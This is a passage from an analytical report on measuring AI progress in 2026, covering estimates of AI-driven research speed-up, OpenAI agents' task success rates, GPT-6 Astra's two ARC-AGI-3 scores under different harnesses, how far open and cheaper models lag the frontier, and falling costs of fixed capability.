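Anthropic's published estimates rose over the autumn. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model in September 2026, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The estimate in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 in about six weeks therefore doesn't mean that progress sped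 up that much in that time.

### One company and the whole frontier

METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It says the difference from 1.9 may arise because Anthropic's older scores are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies'.

Catching up is another likely part of the explanation, since a company that moves from behind the frontier into the lead has to improve faster than the frontier, even if the frontier never speeds up. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late September 2025, has an ECI of 146.9, about three points below GPT-5, the record-holder at the time. Claude Fable 5 took the record the following June with 162.5. Anthropic gained about 22 points a year between these two Claude models, while the frontier gained about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and Fable 5. These rates are rough because each comes from a single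 pair of models.

OpenAI keeps its own version of the index too. It has the leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 since late 2024, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The estimates of the speed-up are therefore quite far apart:

| Estimate | Whose models | New rate ÷ old rate |
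|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic's | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's | 1.7 |
| METR | Anthropic's, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR | All developers' | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's index ÷ Epoch's | Leading models | 1.2 |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because the periods overlap and the two indexes may use different benchmarks. It conflicts with any claim that progress has doubled in speed across the whole frontier, but not with METR's 1.9, which concerns Anthropic alone.

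Epoch's public scores don't establish whether progress sped up in 2026. The top score rose by about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Including the records set in the autumn by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 raises the rate since GPT-5 to about 19 points a year. That would be an increase of about 30%, but it rests on two models, far fewer than the six required in the example above. The public rate is the better one for updating an old study of a commercial chatbot, because neither the researchers nor their readers can use Anthropic's unreleased models.

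### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Steady growth in training compute, the processing power used to train a model, can keep a trend line rising steadily. Compute could make the line steeper only by growing faster than before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration.

METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this very uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. AI mostly helps by assisting human researchers. METR was told that fully autonomous contributions are still less important, though it saw some signs that they would soon matter more.

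Staff gave much higher estimates of AI's help. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's speed. If AI made half the steps in a research project 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the project would go only 1.85 times as fast.

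Other evidence on productivity has similar problems. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming a line of code is as useful and concise as before 2025. He notes that others at METR disagree. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated their gains from AI.

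Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only training compute, so spending on experiments, data or staff could still have contributed. If those inputs explain most of the acceleration, METR's 80% share is too high. METR had internal data that the economists lacked, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking how much difference those data made.

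Anthropic had also been watching for a doubling. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These estimates are so uncertain that it makes little practical difference whether the central figure is just below or just above two.

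METR says its overall estimate could be too high, because AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. METR says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects on real work.

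### What OpenAI's agents do at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report dated 18 November, tries to measure the effect on real work. It estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

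The rates vary widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, 35% when launching one, and 25% when writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

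These differences make the overall trend hard to interpret. Suppose researchers gave agents only monitoring tasks, with a 79% success rate, and tasks involving code for running models, with a 25% success rate. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to two fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The trend could also understate improvement, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work.

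Researchers used agents much more. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices, 62% more than in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. These figures measure how much work agents attempt, and much of that work may be worth little. In an earlier report in September, OpenAI cautioned that more code doesn't necessarily mean more research progress, and that the supply of computing power may increasingly limit how fast experiments can run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

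OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the specialists in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

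Even so, the researchers value the agents highly. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than have a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The poll is better evidence that the agents are useful than that they can work alone.

### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, bases his criticism of METR's chart on figures like these. He calculates that agents complete real tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Forecasts that convert ECI scores into METR time horizons give lengths that are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted lengths more than 100 times too long.

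Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might need only a tenth of the time. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to about 3, which is less than two doublings, or about half a year of progress on METR's recent trend.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap kept growing from June to October. His evidence for this comes only from OpenAI, because the Google data cover a single period.

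OpenAI's published success rates give a rough way to check this claim. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope, and OpenAI gives success rates for two lengths of task. Treating those lengths as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middles of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale, gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
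| Slope (β) | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon more than doubled, with a doubling time of about five months, somewhat longer than the 3.6 months in METR's November update. At an 80% success rate, the horizon barely changed, because agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. Naam's chart can therefore look almost flat while another chart of the same agents rises steeply.

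The 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it relies on extending the curve far below the two-hour tasks used to fit it. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would change by only a few minutes. A change in the tasks that researchers delegate could easily produce a three-point difference.

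Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't measure the length of job an agent can reliably do alone in an office. His evidence conflicts with forecasts that treat the two as the same, but not with METR's estimate for Anthropic, which concerns another company, a benchmark index and well-specified tasks. His broader claim that real progress is much slower than forecast is less secure, because it depends heavily on the 80% threshold and on a few months during which the tasks changed.

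### Work that needs judgement

METR's findings on other tasks partly support Naam. In its November update, METR found that models did worse on tasks that called for judgement than on tasks with a clear right answer. OpenAI's researchers similarly complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close checking.

Software projects have the same problem. According to a March 2026 note listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), many AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests would not be merged into the actual software. Passing the tests shows that a fix works in the cases they cover. The people who decide whether to merge it also have to maintain the code afterwards, so they can have good reasons to reject a fix that works.

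Such rejections lower useful performance but don't necessarily change how fast it grows. If maintainers always reject half of the fixes that pass the automatic tests, a model that improves from 40% to 80% on those tests goes from 20% to 40% in mergeable fixes, so both figures double. The automatic score understates progress if newer models also write cleaner code, and overstates it if they get better at passing tests without writing better code. To find out which is happening, maintainers would have to judge several generations of models by the same standard. Until researchers repeat such reviews, the evidence for a speed-up in 2026 applies mainly to work that a computer can check.

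## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The previous record, from July, was 30.16%, so the best score had either doubled or more than tripled in six weeks, depending on the harness.

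### How the games work

Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. At every turn the player sees the grid, then presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to solve by trial and error, and later levels combine the rules the player has worked out so far.

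As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score depends on how many actions the player needs, not just on whether she wins. For each completed level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among the test players who completed the level. A model gets limited extra credit for using fewer actions, and one that uses twice as many scores 25% on the level. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human figure, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

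Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose a model matches the human figure on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions on level 2, which earns 0.25 for that level, and gets stuck on level 4. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3) ÷ 15, or 30%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a different set of 55 "semi-private" games, which it sends to AI companies' servers but doesn't publish.

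### Who manages the memory

A game can last hundreds of turns, and a language model remembers nothing between requests unless some software stores it and supplies it again. The two harnesses do this differently. On the Standard harness, as OpenAI described it in July, a turn goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the current grid and a record of earlier turns.
2. The model reasons privately, then writes a visible reply that ends with an action.
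3. The harness carries out the action, adds the visible reply to the record and discards the private reasoning.
4. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record holds at most about 42 grids. A model that works out a rule on turn 10 has to write it in its reply and keep copying it into later replies, or the rule will eventually be lost.

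The Provider Adapter harness leaves this work to software from the model's maker. OpenAI's system keeps the private reasoning from earlier turns and returns it to the model in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the system replaces it with a summary (compaction). The model can therefore continue with an old plan without having written it in its notes.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs per game below are its total costs divided by 55, the number of games.

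| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost per game | Provider Adapter | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

Human testers cost about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

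Reasoning effort changes the Standard score by up to 45 points but the Provider Adapter score by only three, partly because the Provider Adapter scores are already close to 100%. Maximum effort was also the cheapest setting on both harnesses, perhaps because a model that learns a game sooner needs fewer turns.

The bottom row is surprising because the Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction may therefore explain much of the gain, but ARC Prize did not test the two features separately. Each score also comes from a single run, so "none" may have beaten "low" on the Standard harness by chance.

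### What ARC Prize and OpenAI made of the scores

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize called the results a step change but did not claim that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI). The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

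OpenAI used the higher score, 99.9%, in its launch post. Many reports then compared it with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

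OpenAI had argued in July that the Standard harness treated its models unfairly. The company trains them to use their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex have both memory features switched on. With both features, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much output.

OpenAI's argument about its own products is sound, but the 38.3% made for a misleading headline. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which comes from a different set of games, the semi-private ones. Converting one score to the other is difficult because ARC Prize's paper says the semi-private games are harder, while its testing policy says the public ones are.

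### The trend with each score

The table shows the record scores on the semi-private games. The last column converts them to logits, as in the earlier section on single benchmarks. The logits are only a rough guide here, because an ARC-AGI-3 score also measures efficiency.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% | −5.3 |
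| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | 6.9 |

On the Standard harness, Astra scored about 33 percentage points, or 1.4 logits, higher than Opus 5. The increase is slightly smaller than the one from Sol to Opus 5, so progress across the series is steep but doesn't speed up at the end.

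Ending the series with 99.9% makes the last step 70 points, or 7.7 logits. That is more than the whole gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, and readers of the chart would think AI had made an extraordinary leap in August. The size of the step also depends on which Provider Adapter run the chart uses, because the maximum-effort run scored 98.6%, which has a logit of 4.3, compared with 6.9 for 99.9%.

Even the scores from the Standard harness aren't strictly comparable. In March, ARC Prize first published a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At the time, the human baseline was the tester who used the second-fewest actions. ARC Prize later changed it to the median tester, who is easier to match, and Opus 4.6 took the lead after the rescoring.

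The prompt changed too. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action, so on a harness that keeps only visible replies, they had no notes to use on later turns. The new prompt says explicitly that the model can carry information forward, but ARC Prize didn't retest the six models that had used the old one. The March leader was probably less affected, since ARC Prize noticed the problem only in GPT and Gemini models.

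Effort and budget also varied between tests. *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at that setting, although the two companies may not use "high" to mean the same amount of computation. The testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but Astra's Standard runs cost between $26,000 and $50,000. If the limit cut short some of the older models' games, part of the later improvement came from a larger budget. These differences could not explain a rise from below 1% to 62.7%, but they could change the size of individual steps within it.

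### Other ways to raise a score without a new model

Developers can also build knowledge of a benchmark into the harness. In a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around three of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that such a harness adds human strategies for particular games and doesn't make the model better at new ones.

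General tools don't guarantee a high score either. In May, a version of the OpenClaw harness with memory and code execution scored 5.2% on the public games, at about $116 a game, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. DreamTeam, a system of six cooperating agents, scored 38.1% at $720 a game. These harnesses may have used different models, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to their designs alone.

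Raising reasoning effort often brings smaller gains at higher settings. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles, Opus 4.8 scored 62.2% at low effort for $1.68 a task, 71.7% at medium for $2.39 and 72.1% at high for $2.74. A study that tested only the low setting would have missed a gain of about ten points for about a dollar more per task. A reported score may also come from a setting that customers can't buy. TNW writes that after Astra's launch, OpenAI doubled Sol's published score on a security benchmark by using a reasoning level it doesn't sell.

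Giving a model more attempts has a similar effect. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8% on the 400 public tasks of the original ARC-AGI with 6 samples per task, and 91.5% with 1,024. The larger run cost $1,900 a task at the price ARC Prize later used. Most users would never pay that much for one puzzle, so the higher score is a poor guide to what o3 would do for them.

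A more elaborate harness isn't always better. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, with the harnesses it normally uses to measure time horizons, and found no significant advantage for either product. METR had already chosen its own harnesses to suit the models, whereas the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 is deliberately minimal, which leaves much more room for better memory to help.

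### What to hold fixed

One approach is to give every model the same harness. If the tools, prompt and budget also stay the same, a higher score must come from the model or from chance. ARC Prize originally allowed only this approach on its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the work of people who built software around it.

But the same harness can suit some models better than others. Deleting private reasoning hurts a model more if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, the shared harness wasn't neutral even between the two leading companies. The harness can also make progress look slower than it is if developers improve how models use memory while the test keeps that memory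 switched off.

The line between model and harness also moves. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, and OpenAI later built it into o1. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from today's harnesses will become part of models in the same way. A rule that allows only "the model itself" will therefore allow more software each year.

The alternative is to test each model with the best general-purpose harness its maker offers. This is closer to what a customer gets, and better for judging whether an old study of a commercial tool still applies. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts settings that are available to all users and weren't designed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledges that different settings make comparisons between companies less equal, but accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost.

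However, a trend line made this way can credit a new model with gains that an older one could also have made. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, though clearing a level doesn't necessarily earn full marks for efficiency. If that result holds on the semi-private games, the July model could already have closed much of the apparent gap between July's record and Astra's 99.9%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses each model's best result on a benchmark, has the same problem when only the newer models get the newer tools.

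Running the old and new models on both harnesses would separate the two effects. For the semi-private games, one of the four results is missing:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not published |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's test on the public games allows a rough estimate of how Sol would score on the semi-private games with the two memory features. The features raised Sol's score on the public games by 1.4 logits, and the same gain on the semi-private games would take it from 7.8% to about 25%. A fair comparison using OpenAI's memory features would then set Astra's 99.9% against about 25% rather than 7.8%, which would still leave Astra far ahead.

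Evaluators rarely fill such gaps, because old models attract little attention and retesting them is expensive. ARC Prize estimated that rerunning six models with its new prompt would cost $40,000. Without retests, an old study can understate what the same model does in a newer product. A trend line based on release dates can't correct for this, especially when the paper leaves out the harness and settings.

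## How soon cheaper and open models reach the frontier's level

Many AI users don't use the record-setting model. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that frontier models' share of American businesses' AI usage fell from about 53% in early August 2026 to 45% by September. People who use other models get the frontier's level of capability later, when a cheaper model or an open-weight one (whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) reaches it.

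### Lag in months and in points

A model's frontier lag is the time between its release and the earlier date when the frontier first reached its score. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in Epoch AI's September table. The first model to score at least that much was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March with a score of 158.6. Kimi K3 was therefore 133 days, or 4.4 months, behind.

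The lag in points compares two models on the same day. Claude Fable 5 held the record that July with 162.5, so Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind. The frontier's rate of progress connects the two measures:

gap in points ≈ lag in years × frontier's points per year

At 14 points a year, a lag of 4.4 months equals 5.1 points, almost exactly the real gap. A four-month lag equals 4.7 points.

The conversion from months to points is less accurate when the frontier advances faster or slower than average. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 16 June 2026 with an ECI of 152.0. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level 6.9 months earlier, which converts to about 8 points, but GLM-5.2 was 10.5 points behind Fable 5. The gap was larger because the frontier had risen at a rate of more than 16 points a year over those months, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored a point higher than GLM-5.2.

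If the frontier speeds up, open models' lag in months can shrink while their gap in points grows. Suppose that open models are four months behind a frontier that rises by 14 points a year, a gap of 4.7 points. The frontier's rate then doubles to 28 points a year, and open developers cut their lag to three months. They are now 7 points behind. Open models could therefore be reported as catching up or falling behind, depending on the measure. The lag in months matters more to someone who wants to know when a capability will be widely available, and the gap in points matters more to someone choosing between two models today.

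The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind the frontier when it came out in January 2026. By 19 April, the day before its successor Kimi K2.6 appeared, it was 8.4 months behind, because its score had stayed the same while time passed. K2.6 was 5.0 months behind at release. Measuring only on release days therefore understates the lag that users of these models experience on an average day.

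### Open-weight models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been three months behind the frontier on average since January 2023, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its estimate for 1 January to 28 May 2026 was four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

The four-month lag and the 8-point gap don't match, since 8 points is about seven months of progress at the usual rate. The mismatch comes mostly from Epoch's lenient rule for measuring the lag. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the record-holder was not significantly better. To test this, it refits the index many times on resampled benchmark scores, and it counts the open model as having plausibly caught up if that model beats the old record-holder in at least 5% of the fits. If Epoch instead required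 the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months, which is 7 points at the usual rate.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The 2026 estimate covers only five months, in which the best open-weight model changed two or three times, so shifting one release by a few weeks could have changed the average noticeably.

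Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than it estimates. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones, and the index can include only models with enough public results.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute measured how far open models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which another Chinese company had released in April. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before it at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched a model from five months before it.

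AISI also gave the models simulated networks to attack. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

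Overall, open models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from this result. It also doesn't predict that open models will keep this pace, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

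Other measurements of the same two models support that warning. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) subtracts dates using the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and finds that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. According to Signal and Syntax, the US government's testing centre CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind on tests from several fields. The ECI row below uses the strict rule, which requires the earlier model's score to be at least as high.

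| Measure | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | almost 7 months | at least 7 months |
| ECI | 6.9 months | 8.5 months |
| CAISI, several fields | | about 8 months |

GLM-5.2's lag is twice as long in the fourth row as in the first, although both rows use indexes meant to measure general capability. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 is 4.5 points below GPT-5.4, the model it matches on the other index. Anyone who quotes a lag therefore needs to name the test as well as the model.

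Most of the lags Epoch AI has measured in particular fields are at the longer end. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of whether models can understand photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag there could mean a very large difference in ability. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

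### Tiers within one company's range

Companies with closed models sell cheaper versions too. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the most cost-efficient. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored them at 59, 55 and 51 at maximum reasoning effort. Sol cost $1.04 per task, Terra about half as much and Luna about a fifth as much. Sol scored one point below Anthropic's Fable 5 at roughly a third of the cost.

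Terra, the mid-priced GPT-5.6 model, is a poor choice. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every Terra setting, some setting of Sol or Luna either scored higher at no extra cost or scored the same for less. A cheap model at high reasoning effort can outperform a mid-priced model at low effort, so buyers need to know both the tier and the reasoning effort to judge value for money.

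Tier names are even less informative across generations. The newsletter Latent Space points out that GPT-5.4, at a very high effort setting, had scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Luna. OpenAI's cheapest tier had therefore matched its main model from four months earlier. Epoch's table shows the same pattern repeatedly. For each cheaper model below, the third column gives the first model from the same company that scored at least as high.

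| Cheaper model | ECI | First model from the same company at that level | ECI | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 143.0 | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 143.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (March 2026) | 149.3 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | 155.9 | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 155.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026) | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | 5.1 |

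Haiku, Anthropic's smallest tier, took less than five months to reach the score of what had been the company's largest model. Scores under the Opus name rose from 143.0 for Opus 4 in May 2025 to 161.6 for Opus 5 in July 2026. A hospital that approved "Claude Opus" in May 2025 and still relied on that approval in July 2026 would have been using a tool that scored almost 19 points higher than the one it had examined.

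Sometimes the lower tier catches up almost immediately. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the tier above, and said that Opus 5.5 performed like Fable 5.1 on much of the work. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, less than Opus 5.

Epoch's figures support this claim, which the company made about its own product. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1 (see the section on the ECI). If the errors follow a bell curve, Astra is 0.6 standard errors ahead of Opus 5.5 and 2.3 ahead of Fable 5.1. The two Claude models could have equal scores only if Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 were about four times as uncertain as its lead over Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 therefore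 probably scores higher than Fable 5.1 on the ECI, despite its lower tier.

### The price of a fixed capability

Researchers can fix a score and track the price of reaching it, instead of fixing the price and tracking the scores. In a July note, METR (2026) defines this measure as the lowest spending at which a model reaches a target score. It has a value only for models that can reach the target, so it can't describe progress beyond the current frontier.

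Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated in autumn 2026 that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after four quarters (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall per year. Their method, described in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For each score, they find the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting all the tokens the model used. The result is the price a customer would pay if they always switched to the cheapest adequate model.

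In January 2025, an OpenAI model answered 81% of the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, at an average cost of $0.30 per question. (Pplware calls the model o3, but the release date it gives, 31 January, is that of the smaller o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall in cost. That is close to 100-fold per year, so this example is far from typical.

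Costs fell at quite different speeds depending on the kind of task and on how new the level of performance was:

| | Fall per quarter | Equivalent fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 9-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Level that a model has just reached | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 5-fold |

The last two rows are averages over the five benchmarks, only three of which clearly show the slowdown. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Emberson and Roodman suggest, but did not test, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra for it until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper computation.

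Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate a slower fall in price of 5- to 10-fold per year, also for fixed benchmark performance. The table above suggests one reason for the difference, which is that a sample gives a faster rate when more of its performance levels were reached recently. The two studies also used different benchmarks, and Epoch's study includes models from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI sharply cut the prices of its smaller models. Emberson and Roodman warn against treating their figure as exact, because they have only three years of data and there are several reasonable ways to average it.

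Gundlach and colleagues report that although the price of any fixed level of capability falls, much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models. A frontier trend line that ignores price therefore rises faster than the capability available to a customer on a fixed budget.

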